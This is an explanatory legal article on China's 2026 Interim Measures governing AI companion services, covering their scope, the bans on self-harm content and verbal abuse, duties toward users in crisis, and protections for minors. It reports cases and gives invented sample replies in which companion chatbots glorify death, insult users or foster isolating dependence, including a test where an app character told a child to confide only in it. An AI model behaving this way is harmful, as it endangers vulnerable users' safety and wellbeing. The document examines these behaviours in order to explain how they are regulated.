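# China's rules on self-harm content, verbal abuse and users in crisis for human-like AI services

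## The 2026 Measures and the services they cover

The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services (the Measures) are China's first rules specifically for AI companions, which are chatbots, virtual characters and similar services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They ban verbal abuse of users and content that encourages self-harm or suicide, and they require providers to act when a user shows signs of crisis. They also regulate children's access, the use of chat records to train models, and how easily a user can leave a conversation.

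Five central government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), jointly issued the Measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The other four are the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The CAC had earlier published a draft under its own name alone, and its notice (国家互联网信息办公室 [CAC], 2025) invited public comment from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026.

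### Legal rank

The Measures are a departmental rule (*bumen guizhang*), a fairly low form of national law made by ministries and agencies. Departmental rules rank below administrative regulations, which are issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Those regulations rank below statutes, which are passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. If a departmental rule conflicts with a statute or an administrative regulation, the higher-ranking law prevails. Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry also may not use a departmental rule to add to people's duties without a basis in a statute or a State Council instrument.

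Article 1 bases the Measures on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online, according to the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所. None of these deals specifically with AI. China has no general AI statute, so the regulators had to rely on related laws, as 贾 and 龙 (2026) observed in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary on the draft for the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

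The Measures' low rank affects how penalties work under Article 30. When a provider breaks the Measures, the authorities first apply the penalties in existing statutes and administrative regulations. The Measures' own sanctions apply only where those laws provide no penalty.

### Why China wrote separate rules

A CAC official gave the government's reasons on the day of publication. Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the official said human-like services had grown quickly in cultural communication, childcare and company for the elderly. The official added that this growth had raised worries about harm to minors, information security, users' health and safety, and "deeper ethical problems".

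For *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”* (2026), 邹 and 刘 searched an app store for "AI companion" and found more than a hundred apps. Downloads ranged from about a dozen to several hundred thousand, and age labels from 4 to 18. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that some users built lovers modelled on television characters, and others recreated dead relatives with customised voices. As early as April 2023, the developer MiniMax pulled its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content.

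Most of the figures on children in this debate come from a survey that the China Youth and Children Research Center, a research institute, ran from June to August 2025 in seven regions, including Beijing, Guangdong and Henan, with a team led by Sun Hongyan (Zou, 2026, *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*). 人民日报's *孩子“只想和AI聊天，不想和真人聊天”，如何引导？* (2026), an article from the party newspaper People's Daily, gives the fullest numbers. Of 8,563 primary and secondary pupils, 61.7% had used AI. The rate was higher in primary school (60.0%) than in junior secondary school (56.1%). Asked what they used it for, 71.0% chose homework help and 35.2% chose chatting with AI or telling it what was on their minds. 46.4% would confide in AI rather than in the people around them when troubled, and 21.5% "only" wanted to chat with AI and not with real people.

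The 46.4% is a share of pupils who use AI, or about 29% of the whole sample. The 71.0% for homework must also be a share of users, since only 61.7% of the sample had used AI. The 21.5% probably has the same base, which would make it roughly 13% of all pupils. Press reports often present these percentages as shares of all children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), for example, reports "more than 20 percent" directly after the size of the full sample. More pupils said they would confide in AI (46.4%) than listed chatting or confiding among their uses (35.2%), so the larger number is better read as an attitude than as a habit.

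The survey shows that a large minority of Chinese schoolchildren treat AI as someone to talk to. It covered generative AI in general, so the finding applies to homework assistants as well as companion apps. According to Zou, 21% reported anxiety from using AI too much, but the press reports of the survey give no figure for self-harm. The state broadcaster CCTV carried the results in December 2025, weeks before the draft appeared (帅, 马 and colleagues, 2025, *“AI带娃”靠谱吗?*). Sun later called the Measures a timely response to the risks she had studied, in an interview with 钟 (2026, *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*).

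In June 2025, the Shanghai branch of the CAC summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an AI chat app, over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors, Sixth Tone reports. A summons (*yuetan*) is a formal interview in which officials tell a company to correct a problem, and it carries no fine in itself. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) cite Chinese media reports alleging that AI chat software, including Zhumengdao, had induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist. They discuss the case alongside the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who shot himself in February 2024 after long immersion in conversations with a character on Character.AI.

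Regulators could already act against sexual content that reached children before the Measures, as the Shanghai summons showed ten months earlier. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, ban unlawful output and harm to others' physical or mental health. They also require steps against over-reliance by minors and security assessments for services able to sway public opinion. According to the official briefing *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, regulators wrote the rules in response to false information, misuse of personal data, weak data security and bias. But by 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, regulators saw emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users as risks that the 2023 rules did not fully address. Those rules remain in force, and providers of human-like services must follow both them and the Measures.

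### What counts as a human-like service

Article 2 applies the Measures to AI services that offer the public in mainland China continuous emotional interaction by simulating a natural person's personality traits, thinking patterns and communication style. The article gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples of this interaction, which may use text, images, audio or video.

The definition has three elements, and a service must have all of them, as 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, points out in an essay for the Internet Law Review:

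- **Simulated personality.** The service behaves like a particular someone, with a character and a manner of speaking. A mood diary that returns fixed tips imitates nobody.
- **Emotional interaction.** The exchange concerns the user's feelings or the relationship itself. A navigation assistant with a cheerful voice has a persona, but it only gives directions.
- **Continuity.** The interaction goes on over time. A customer-service bot that calms an angry customer once, and never meets that customer again, lacks this element.

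Whether the Measures cover a service depends mainly on whether the interaction is continuous. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, another Han Kun commentary, call continuity the key to distinguishing a one-off customer-service chat from long-term companionship. This criterion was added late. Article 2 of the draft covered any product or service that simulated human traits and engaged in emotional interaction, without a duration requirement. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) read the draft as part of an effort to govern a category that included "personalized virtual assistants" and "interactive chatbots", which would cover a large part of the consumer AI market.

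The final version also added exclusions. The Measures do not apply to customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or scientific research, provided that the service does not involve continuous emotional interaction. Because of this condition, the exclusions add little to the basic definition, which already leaves out a tutoring app that offers no such interaction. If the same app starts to act as a child's friend, the exclusion no longer applies, even if the app is labelled as education. 张 gives a similar example of a product marketed as a "study companion" whose flattery makes minors emotionally dependent.

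### Where the line is unclear

General assistants are the hardest case. Products such as ByteDance's Doubao or Alibaba's Qwen answer questions and draft documents, and judged by those functions, they fall outside the Measures. Yet people confide in them, sometimes every night for months. 张 calls it "function drift" when one person's use turns a question-answering tool into a companion in practice, though the company has changed nothing.

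张 thinks the Measures lean clearly towards judging a service by the provider's purpose and the product's main function, rather than by what the user does with it. The wording of Article 2 supports this, since it concerns services that someone provides. But Article 22 requires a safety assessment both when a provider launches a human-like service and when it adds related functions, so a single feature inside a larger app can bring the provider under the Measures. The big companies seem to have understood the Measures this way, because around the start date they closed the companion features inside their assistants and kept the assistants themselves. It remains uncertain whether the Measures cover the ordinary chat window, where a user can still talk about a bad week.

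The gap could matter a great deal for safety. 张 cites a review of 71 news articles about mental-health crises linked to chatbots, which described 36 cases, including suicides and psychiatric admissions. 张 reports that ChatGPT, a general assistant, accounted for 71.8% of the cases where the platform was known. No whole number of cases out of 36 gives that percentage, but 51 of the 71 articles would, so the figure may measure how often the press wrote about ChatGPT. ChatGPT also has far more users than any companion app, so a high count is weak evidence of the risk per user. Still, the review shows that serious cases occur on general assistants, which a rule aimed at companion products might not cover.

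The Measures also do not specify how to measure "continuous". It might mean daily contact, a certain number of hours, or the user's sense of a stable relationship. 张 argues that the regulators did not need to set a number, but accepts that not having one gives enforcers wide discretion and makes compliance harder to design. A company might deliberately interrupt deep conversations so that no continuous story forms, which could cut off a user who is describing a crisis.

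董 and 汪 see the main weakness as the term "emotional interaction", which they find too abstract. They would look for four signs: repeated exchanges with the same user, replies shaped by that user's history, responses that go beyond the task into comfort or companionship, and a purpose other than getting something done. A service would not need to show all four. A general assistant with a long memory and a warm manner could therefore come close to being covered, even if its maker sells it as a work tool. However, under their proposed definition, coverage also depends on whether an emotional relationship is a main function or feature of the service.

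Characters in video games raise a similar difficulty. A player may talk for weeks to an AI-driven companion in a role-playing game that has a personality and responds to the player's moods. Article 2 has no exclusion for games. 董 and 汪 propose one for characters whose conversation stays within the game's plot and gameplay and avoids high-risk subjects such as mental health and self-harm. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots has a similar exclusion. Until the regulators adopt such an exclusion, a game studio has to judge from the three elements alone whether the Measures cover its game.

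Companion robots have more recently tested the scope of the Measures. At the end of June 2026 a manufacturer unveiled a full-size humanoid robot and announced more than 13,000 orders before the launch event had finished, according to 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). The law professor Zhang Li told the newspaper that the Measures already cover continuous emotional interaction, but that a robot is a composite product and needs more detailed standards and liability rules. The final Article 2 refers only to "services", where the draft had "products or services". The robot's conversation probably still falls under the Measures, but the issues raised by its cameras and moving limbs have to be dealt with under other rules.

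The Measures also leave some doubt about who counts as a provider. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or individual that uses AI to offer human-like services, but the final text dropped the definition, as 董 and 汪 note. Many companion apps run on another company's model. The 2023 rules expressly count a company that offers generative AI through a programming interface as a provider. The Measures have no such clause, so it is unclear whether the model's developer shares the app operator's duties.

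### Foreign providers

Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures cover services run from abroad. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft did not limit providers to Chinese companies, and that its wording about serving the public within China could cover a service offered from outside the country. The final Article 2 keeps that wording. Latham & Watkins write that the final Measures, unlike the 2023 rules, do not address foreign providers, and that it "appears unlikely" that they extend offshore.

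The second reading seems stronger, because Article 22 requires a provider to send its safety assessment to the internet regulator of the province where it is located, and a company with no presence in China has no such province. But the practical difference may be small. Article 20 of the 2023 rules allows the CAC to have technical measures taken against generative AI services from abroad that break Chinese law, and a foreign companion chatbot is also a generative AI service.

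## The bans on self-harm content and verbal abuse

Article 8(2) of the Measures prohibits providers of human-like services from generating content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide, or that damages users' physical health in similar ways. It also prohibits them from generating verbal abuse or other content that damages users' dignity and mental health. The Measures define none of these terms. 段 and colleagues call this provision the "life and health red line" and read it as a direct response to cases around the world in which chatbots triggered extreme behaviour.

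### "Encourage", "glorify" and "hint at"

The three verbs in the Chinese text, which Xinhua carried on the day the Measures took effect, are *guli* (鼓励), *meihua* (美化) and *anshi* (暗示).

The plainest term, *guli* (to encourage), covers urging a user towards self-harm and probably also approving of a plan the user has already described. *Meihua*, literally "to make beautiful", covers replies that glorify suicide, for instance by presenting it as noble or as a release from pain, even if they don't recommend it.

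*Anshi* is much harder to interpret. In everyday Chinese it means to convey something without saying it outright, and in psychology it means suggestion, as in hypnosis. The ban could therefore cover any indirect reference to self-harm, or only replies that indirectly give users the idea or reinforce it. Latham & Watkins translates the word as "implies", which is closer to the broad reading.

But under the broad reading, a chatbot could ask openly about suicide, because an open question hints at nothing, yet it would break the rule by asking gently whether the user was thinking of "doing something". The narrow reading avoids this odd result. It also fits the neighbouring verbs, which both describe a favourable attitude to self-harm, and it stops a provider from arguing that its chatbot never used the word "suicide". If a user writes that his family would be happier without him and the chatbot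 replies that he may be right, it has hinted at suicide without naming it.

The CAC's 2020 rules on online content, the *网络信息内容生态治理规定*, also use the word *anshi*, treating sexual innuendo (*xing anshi*) as an example of material likely to make people think of sex. That test is based on the effect on the audience, which suits chatbots because a regulator could hardly prove what a model intended. Applied literally to suicide, though, it would cover every reply that brought the subject to mind, including helpful ones. A workable version would consider how someone in the user's state of mind would probably take the reply. That depends on the earlier conversation, because "you can rest now" is kind after a user describes a long shift but could sound like encouragement to die after a user says goodbye.

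### How far the two lists extend

Both halves of the sentence contain the word *deng* (等), roughly "etc." *Deng* can also end a complete list, but after a single example such as verbal abuse, it almost certainly means the list is incomplete. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) translates the phrase as "verbal abuse or other harmful forms of interaction".

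The words after *deng* ("etc.") limit what else each ban covers. The self-harm list ends with damage to physical health, so it could extend to praise for extreme dieting or a dangerous dare. The verbal abuse list ends with damage to dignity and mental health, so it could extend to threats or humiliation. Lawyers usually interpret an open list by its examples, so the bans should not cover a bad recipe or a tactless joke.

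This division leaves one case unclear. If a reply glorifies suicide and the user is badly distressed but physically unhurt, the harm is to mental health, which appears only in the verbal abuse half. The list in that half is open-ended, so it probably covers the case. It would also be strange if the ban on glorifying suicide depended on whether the harm was physical or mental.

### Verbal abuse

The Chinese term for verbal abuse is *yuyan baoli* (语言暴力), literally "language violence". The nearest regulated concept is online violence (*wangluo baoli*), the usual Chinese term for cyberbullying. The CAC and three other bodies issued rules on it in 2024. According to China Daily's *Regulation to target online insults, rumors* (2024), those rules define it as illegal or harmful content targeting individuals, including insults, rumours, defamation, discrimination, invasion of privacy and belittling.

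In 2023 the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security issued guiding opinions on punishing online violence, the *关于依法惩治网络暴力违法犯罪的指导意见*. The opinions describe people who wantonly post abuse, defamation or private information about an individual, often a stranger. Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court explained at the press conference on the opinions that online violence is not a separate offence in law. The term covers several kinds of wrong, such as insult, defamation and misuse of personal information.

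These texts therefore do not provide a ready-made legal test for the Measures, but the types of content they list are useful. Insults, belittling and discrimination can all occur in a private chat. Much of the rest of the list concerns public attacks that damage the victim's reputation. Nobody else hears what a companion app tells its user, so the harm must come from the words' effect on that user.

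China's law against domestic violence may be a closer parallel. It treats frequent verbal abuse and intimidation between family members as a form of violence, even without a physical attack. A user who has talked to the same virtual partner for months is in a somewhat similar position, because the partner's opinion matters to them. If the parallel holds, repetition and the relationship should carry weight, although Article 8(2) does not require that abuse be frequent.

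Insults aimed at someone other than the user fall under a different item, Article 8(1), a long list of generally illegal content that includes insulting or defaming others. If a companion mocks the user's sister, for example, the provider could breach that item.

### Whether a user must come to harm

Both halves of Article 8(2) refer to content that damages (*sunhai*, 损害) the user. This could mean that the content must actually have hurt someone, or only that it must be of a harmful kind.

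The CAC's draft was closer to requiring actual harm. Article 7(5) prohibited damaging users' physical health "by means of" encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide, so the forbidden act was the damage itself. In the final text, the forbidden act is generating content, and the words about damage describe that content, so a provider can break the rule before anyone reads the reply.

Article 30, on penalties, supports the same reading. It sets a higher band of fines for violations that endanger life or health and have harmful consequences, which implies that a provider can break the Measures without such consequences. A purely preventive rule would also make little sense if regulators could enforce it only after an injury.

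Article 8(4) bans content for minors that "may" (*keneng*, 可能) affect their physical or mental health. The drafters left that word out of Article 8(2), and the difference would have no purpose if a mere possibility of harm were enough for adults too. The most natural reading is that Article 8(2) bans content that would ordinarily harm the user who receives it, even without proof that it did.

Cui Jingzi, a postdoctoral researcher in law at the Beijing Institute of Technology, points out in 法治日报 that the Civil Code allows damages for mental suffering only where the harm is serious, and that ordinary emotional discomfort is not enough. One cruel reply could therefore put the provider in breach of Article 8(2) without entitling the user to damages.

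### What the regulators changed after the draft

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the list binds | Those who provide or use the service | Providers |
| Self-harm content | Harming physical health by encouraging, glorifying or hinting at it: Article 7(5) | Generating such content: Article 8(2) |
| Verbal abuse | Listed beside emotional manipulation: Article 7(5) | Listed alone, followed by "etc.": Article 8(2) |
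| Emotional manipulation | Harm to dignity and mental health: Article 7(5); "emotional traps" that lead to unreasonable decisions: Article 7(6) | Inducing unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights: Article 8(6) |
| Induced dependence | Not allowed as a design goal: Article 9 | Banned as an activity: Article 8(5); not allowed as a service goal: Article 10 |
| Harmful content for minors | No separate item | Article 8(4) |

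The draft's list applied to "providing and using" human-like services. Under a literal reading, a user who asked a chatbot to insult him might have broken a rule meant to protect him. It would have made more sense to target users who build abusive characters and share them. The final Article 8 covers only the provision of services, so the provider is responsible for what such a character generates. Users remain subject to other laws, including the 2023 rules on generative AI, which apply to both use and provision.

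Emotional manipulation was originally listed next to verbal abuse, as another way of damaging dignity and mental health. It is now in Article 8(6), which concerns decisions. That item fits well when a companion exploits a user's loneliness to sell expensive virtual gifts, but less well when it sulks for days and makes the user feel guilty and worthless, if the user never buys or signs anything.

Other provisions partly fill the gap. The open list in Article 8(2) can include manipulation that damages mental health. Article 8(5) covers excessive catering to users and inducing dependence or addiction, where this damages their real relationships. Article 10 forbids providers from making control of users' psychology a goal of the service, and Article 19 forbids them from prolonging a conversation to stop a user from leaving. But the draft had named this conduct directly, and a regulator now has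 to choose which of these provisions to apply.

Article 8(5) seems to require damage to real relationships, so it may not protect a user who has no friends, even though that user may be the most dependent of all. In the same newspaper article, Cui says regulators should turn the general bans on manipulation into standards that can be checked. She would start by blacklisting two designs: making users feel guilty when they try to leave, and promising exclusive affection to get them to pay. This seems sound because an inspector can find these designs in a product without measuring users' feelings.

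### The lower threshold for minors

Article 8(4) covers content generated for users under 18 that may lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, produce extreme emotions in them or draw them into bad habits. Its list is also open-ended. English-language reports can make the rule sound narrower. For example, *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026) refers to content that "could encourage unsafe behavior". The Chinese text refers to imitation, and a child can imitate behaviour that a chatbot describes without encouraging it.

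The wording comes largely from the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online, in force since January 2024. Those regulations ban online content that lures minors into self-harm or suicide, but require only a prominent warning before material that may prompt imitation or extreme emotions. The Measures ban human-like services from generating this milder material for minors.

This matters for stories, games and sad conversations. A companion app has to decide with each reply whether a 13-year-old should be shown the next paragraph, while a novel can carry a warning on its cover. A strict reading of "may" would exclude much ordinary literature. The industry guidance T/CSAC 023-2025 sets content safety requirements for generative AI services used by minors, but it is only a reference for providers and cannot narrow Article 8(4).

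### Six replies

The following replies are invented. The users are adults unless the example mentions a minor.

If a user says she cannot go on, the Measures allow a companion to answer, "Are you thinking about suicide? I'm glad you told me. Is there someone who could be with you tonight?" The reply doesn't encourage or glorify suicide, and it asks about suicide directly rather than hinting at it. Article 13 also requires providers to generate content that encourages users in extreme emotion to seek help. A filter that blocked every mention of suicide would block this reply and leave the user worse off.

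A user is writing a family saga with the chatbot, and one character takes her own life between chapters. The next chapter begins, "For years afterwards her brother laid a place for her at the table." This should be lawful if the user is an adult, since the passage shows grief and doesn't make suicide attractive. But Article 8 has no exception for fiction, so a story that presented the death as a triumph could still count as glorifying suicide. If the user is a minor, it is unclear whether the chapter would be lawful, because it might produce extreme emotions.

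Suppose a despairing user asks what death is like, and the companion describes a quiet place where the two of them will be together. The text clearly bans this reply. It makes death look beautiful, which is the literal meaning of *meihua*, and when said to this user it is also a hint at suicide. The provider cannot defend it by saying that the companion gave no instruction or that the character was only being affectionate.

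If a virtual boyfriend tells a user after an argument, "You're pathetic. Nobody else would put up with you," Article 8(2) bans the message on any ordinary understanding of verbal abuse. The message demeans the user and comes from a character designed to matter to her. It may also discourage her from seeing other people, which would fall under Article 8(5) if the service were encouraging dependence. A grumpy "you never listen" from the same character is different, but the Measures set no line between such a complaint and verbal abuse.

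**An insult the user asked for.** A user asks to be made fun of, and the service replies, "Your haircut looks as if it lost a bet." It is unclear whether the Measures allow this, since Article 8 has no exception for consent. Under Chinese civil law, people cannot give up their personality rights, which include dignity, so a provider could not simply rely on a clause in its user agreement. But an insult that both sides treat as a joke hardly damages dignity or mental health, and most such requests should be safe. If someone asks every night to be told that he is worthless, the insult probably does harm despite his consent, and the request itself may be a sign of crisis.

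The text allows a companion to criticise a user's work bluntly, for example by replying to an essay with "This is weak. The argument collapses on the second page, and you haven't done the reading." In its coverage of the 2023 opinions on online violence, then still a draft, 新民周刊 (2023) reported that one-sided or heated criticism is not unlawful insult unless it is wanton abuse or malicious denigration. That passage concerns people criticising each other online, so it is only an analogy. Article 8(5) also supports allowing blunt criticism. It restricts excessive catering to users, and providers could hardly comply with it if every unwelcome opinion counted as verbal abuse. The reply would be riskier if the companion criticised the user rather than the essay, for example by calling them stupid.

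### How providers comply

Article 8 lists what providers must avoid, and the next three articles set out what they must do. Article 9 requires a system for managing content, with technical measures and staff suited to the service's type, size and users. Article 10 requires providers to launch safety measures at the same time as the functions they protect, and to monitor the service once it is running. Article 11 regulates training data.

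The work starts with cleaning and labelling that data. A provider searches the training text, removes material such as posts that celebrate self-harm, and labels other passages by type. It has to be selective, because if it deleted every conversation about suicide, the model would have few examples of how a kind and sensible person answers, and might do badly on the supportive reply above. A national standard for training data, GB/T 45652-2025, has separate requirements for the large body of text used in pre-training and the smaller sets used to adjust a finished model. The requirements for the smaller sets may matter more to companion developers, as many of them adjust somebody else's model to give it a personality.

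Article 11 also lists negative sampling and adversarial training as ways to make output safer. In negative sampling, developers show the model examples of unwanted replies so it learns to avoid them. In adversarial training, they look for inputs that make the model fail and retrain it on those failures. Useful tests for a companion app include characters scripted to be cruel or jealous, because the instruction to stay in character conflicts with the instruction not to abuse the user.

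The last safeguard is an output filter, usually a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it and can block or replace it. The Measures do not mention filters by name. Latham & Watkins infer from the phrase "technical measures" in Article 9 that content moderation is essential. They list training-data checks, output filtering and moderation among the ways to comply.

In the related area of online violence, Chinese rules require platforms to have a library of typical features, a library of sample cases and an early-warning model, as 杨世豪 describes in the commentary *治理网络暴力，有“规”更要有“矩”*. A similar library would catch many insults in companion chats, but it would be much less effective against hints (*anshi*), which often consist of harmless words. A filter that relied on words alone could easily block the supportive question about suicide and allow the romantic picture of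 death. To judge hints, the filter needs at least the recent conversation.

For testing, providers can use the national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard covers training data, models and safety measures. The Chinese original has one annex on the main risks in training data and generated content and another on assessment methods. Both annexes are for reference only, and the standard addresses generative AI in general, so a provider still has to write its own test cases for partner personas and grieving users. In its translation note, CSET doubts how far China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models rapidly.

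A provider that does all this will still generate a forbidden reply now and then. Article 8 sets no acceptable error rate, so a single reply can technically break it. Under China's general law on administrative penalties, however, a company that proves it was not at fault escapes punishment, so providers have a strong reason to keep records of their tests, filters and corrections. The limits are still unclear. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) that companies worry about correctly judging the risks and reasonable limits. He thinks providers must review generated content and also do more in product design.

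Article 11 also bears on whether a model's developer shares the app operator's duties, which is unsettled. The article applies to providers that carry out training, but an operator that only sends messages to an outside model may not train anything. 董 and 汪 therefore think the article may also apply to the developer. They would ordinarily limit the developer's duties to matters such as lawful training and basic safety, but would also hold it liable if it does nothing when it knows, or should know, that an app is using the model dangerously. Until regulators settle this, the app operator would be unwise to rely on the developer's filters, since Article 8 applies to whoever provides the service.

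Filtering can also miss emotional manipulation because, as Chen Zihan observes in 法治日报, messages that each comply with the rules can still add up to it. A companion might tell a user on Monday that it missed her, on Wednesday that her friends seem distant, and on Friday that it is the only one who understands. No single message is abusive, so a filter that checks them separately would pass all three. Better software cannot entirely remove this limit. Chen argues that regulation then has to address how the product manages the interaction and the service's goals, which Article 10 covers.

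## What providers must do when a user shows signs of crisis

Article 8 restricts what a companion may generate. Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 set out the provider's duties to protect a user in danger, which start at registration. Article 13, the central provision, sets two levels of response. When a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce soothing replies that encourage the user to seek help. In a life-threatening situation, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Neither level requires a member of staff to join the conversation. 段 and colleagues describe these requirements as a minimum duty to identify and respond to risks, and as a sign that regulators no longer see companion AI as a tool that passively outputs content.

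### Registration

Article 12 requires providers to sign a service agreement with users, have them register, and collect necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The contact gives the provider someone to call in a crisis.

Few apps asked for such details before the Measures took effect. 何欣 (2026) tested ten AI social apps for the newspaper 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily) and published the results on 14 July in *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互*. Only two could check whether a user was a minor. Most of the others let people log in with a code sent to their phone and did not ask for an age, a guardian or an emergency contact. Pengpeng did not require an account.

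钟 found that by August the apps EVE and MoMood were asking self-declared adults for their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number. Several platforms had also started asking for guardians' details in their minors' mode. EVE and MoMood were not among the ten apps in the July test, so the two reports don't show how much any one app changed.

Article 12 does not require the provider to check that the number works or that the contact has agreed to the role. A user could enter an old colleague's number or their own second number. It also has no rule for people who registered before July 2026 and never named a contact. Providers should probably ask them too, because Article 13 has no exception for old accounts.

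The phrase "guardian or emergency contact" also leaves unclear whether a 16-year-old may name a friend instead of a parent. A cautious provider would ask every minor to name a guardian, since Article 14 separately requires providers to support safety alerts to guardians.

### The capacity to respond

Under Article 9, providers need contingency plans for risks and a system for handling emergencies. Article 10 also requires them to have certain abilities, including protecting users' mental health, warning of over-dependence and guiding users on emotional boundaries. These safeguards must be ready at launch, so a company can't release a virtual partner and add crisis detection later.

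These duties apply at all times, so a provider with no crisis procedure breaches them even if none of its users has ever been in danger. A regulator can therefore act before anyone is hurt. Article 23 also requires the safety assessment to cover how providers handle extreme situations.

The Measures don't define the ability to protect mental health, and they don't require a provider to employ a psychologist or have one review its replies. Article 31 requires services that involve health care to also follow the health authorities' rules, which would matter for a companion sold as therapy. Cui Jingzi argues in 法治日报 that providers of services close to counselling should state clearly that the service has no professional qualifications. Such a statement would be useful in a crisis, because users could easily mistake comfort from a character they trust for treatment.

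### Identifying the risk

Article 13 first imposes a general duty on providers to identify safety risks to users promptly, while protecting users' privacy and personal information. Both levels of response then apply when the provider "finds" that a user is in a certain state. A provider can't escape responsibility by not screening conversations at all, because it would then breach the general duty to identify risks.

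An automatic flag almost certainly counts as a finding by the provider. Staff can't read most companion chats as they happen, so the duty would hardly ever arise if only human judgement counted.

The Measures don't prescribe a method for detecting a crisis. A provider could use a word list, a trained classifier or staff review, which differ greatly in accuracy. The privacy condition favours automatic screening, with as few employees as possible reading users' conversations. It doesn't clearly prohibit having an employee check a flagged conversation before the provider calls a relative, and this could prevent some false alarms.

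Article 16 makes it harder to improve crisis detection. Providers may not train models on sensitive personal information from users' chats without separate consent, unless a statute or administrative regulation provides otherwise. Chinese law treats health information as sensitive, so a user's account of suicidal thoughts probably qualifies. A company that wants to train its crisis detector on chats from real crises therefore has to ask those users for consent, and many may refuse.

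### Extreme emotion

At the lower level, the provider must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. The Measures do not define extreme emotion. The word "extreme" should exclude ordinary sadness or a bad day at work, but the term is not limited to despair and could also cover panic or rage. The user does not have to mention suicide for this duty to apply.

A good reply needs to both comfort the user and encourage them to talk to other people. "I'm here, and I'll never leave you" may calm a user, but it gives them no reason to turn to anybody else. Encouraging this is difficult for companion apps, since many of their characters are written to be the most important person in the user's life. In the July test, a character in the app Maoxiang agreed to play the user's father, although the app was in minors' mode, and asked the user to confide only in him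 from then on. That message might soothe a distressed child while steering them away from help. When 何 wrote that they wanted to talk to nobody but the AI, most of the apps did better and pointed them towards parents and friends.

The Measures don't specify what kind of help the reply should recommend, so it would probably be enough to suggest talking to a friend, seeing a doctor or calling a helpline.

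### Life-threatening situations and major property loss

The higher level applies when a user clearly shows an extreme situation that threatens life or health, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, in the wording of the translation by シティユーワ法律事務所. It also applies when the user faces or has already suffered major property loss. In either case, the provider must intervene with necessary measures, such as offering appropriate help, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

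Latham & Watkins summarise the trigger as "self-harm/suicide intent", which is a better reading than a strict one of "carrying out". The strict reading would exclude a user who announces a plan for tonight but has not yet acted, and a call made after the attempt may come too late. The CAC's draft covered users who explicitly raised carrying out suicide or self-harm, and there is no sign that the regulators later wanted providers to wait longer. It is less clear how immediate the intent must be. A student who writes in March that he will kill himself if he fails an exam in June has been explicit, but the threat is conditional and months away.

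The trigger also does not distinguish self-harm from attempted suicide. If a user who has cut herself for years says that she did so again last night but does not want to die, the provider may still have to contact her family.

Lawyers differ on when providers must contact a user's guardian or emergency contact. 段 and colleagues write that providers must do so "when necessary". In the Japanese translation, however, "necessary" describes the intervention measures, and the duty to make contact is unconditional. Latham & Watkins also present contact as compulsory. On this reading, a provider breaks the rule if it contacts nobody because it has decided that the chatbot calmed the user down.

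The property trigger is easiest to understand in cases of fraud. If a retired man tells his AI companion that he is about to send his savings to an "investment adviser" he met online, a call to his daughter could stop the transfer. But the trigger also covers past losses and does not require distress, so it might apply to a calm user who mentions that her business failed last year, even though a call to her husband would serve little purpose.

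Contacting someone also reveals something about the user. Article 16 forbids providers from giving chat data to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the user has clearly agreed. A short call asking the contact to check on the user discloses far less than a copy of the conversation. The Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to process personal information without consent when necessary to protect someone's life or health in an emergency, which should cover the short call. A provider can reduce the remaining doubt by explaining in the service agreement what it would tell the contact and asking the user to agree.

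### Minors and older users

Article 14 gives guardians a role before a crisis becomes life-threatening. The minors' mode must let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of how the child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. The article doesn't define what should trigger an alert, so a provider could alert a parent when a child shows extreme emotion, even though Article 13 requires only a soothing reply at that point.

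Only users under 14 need parental consent. A 15-year-old can sign up for a permitted service without a parent's agreement, but the provider may still have to call that parent in a crisis. Neither article makes an exception for a child whose distress comes from the parent.

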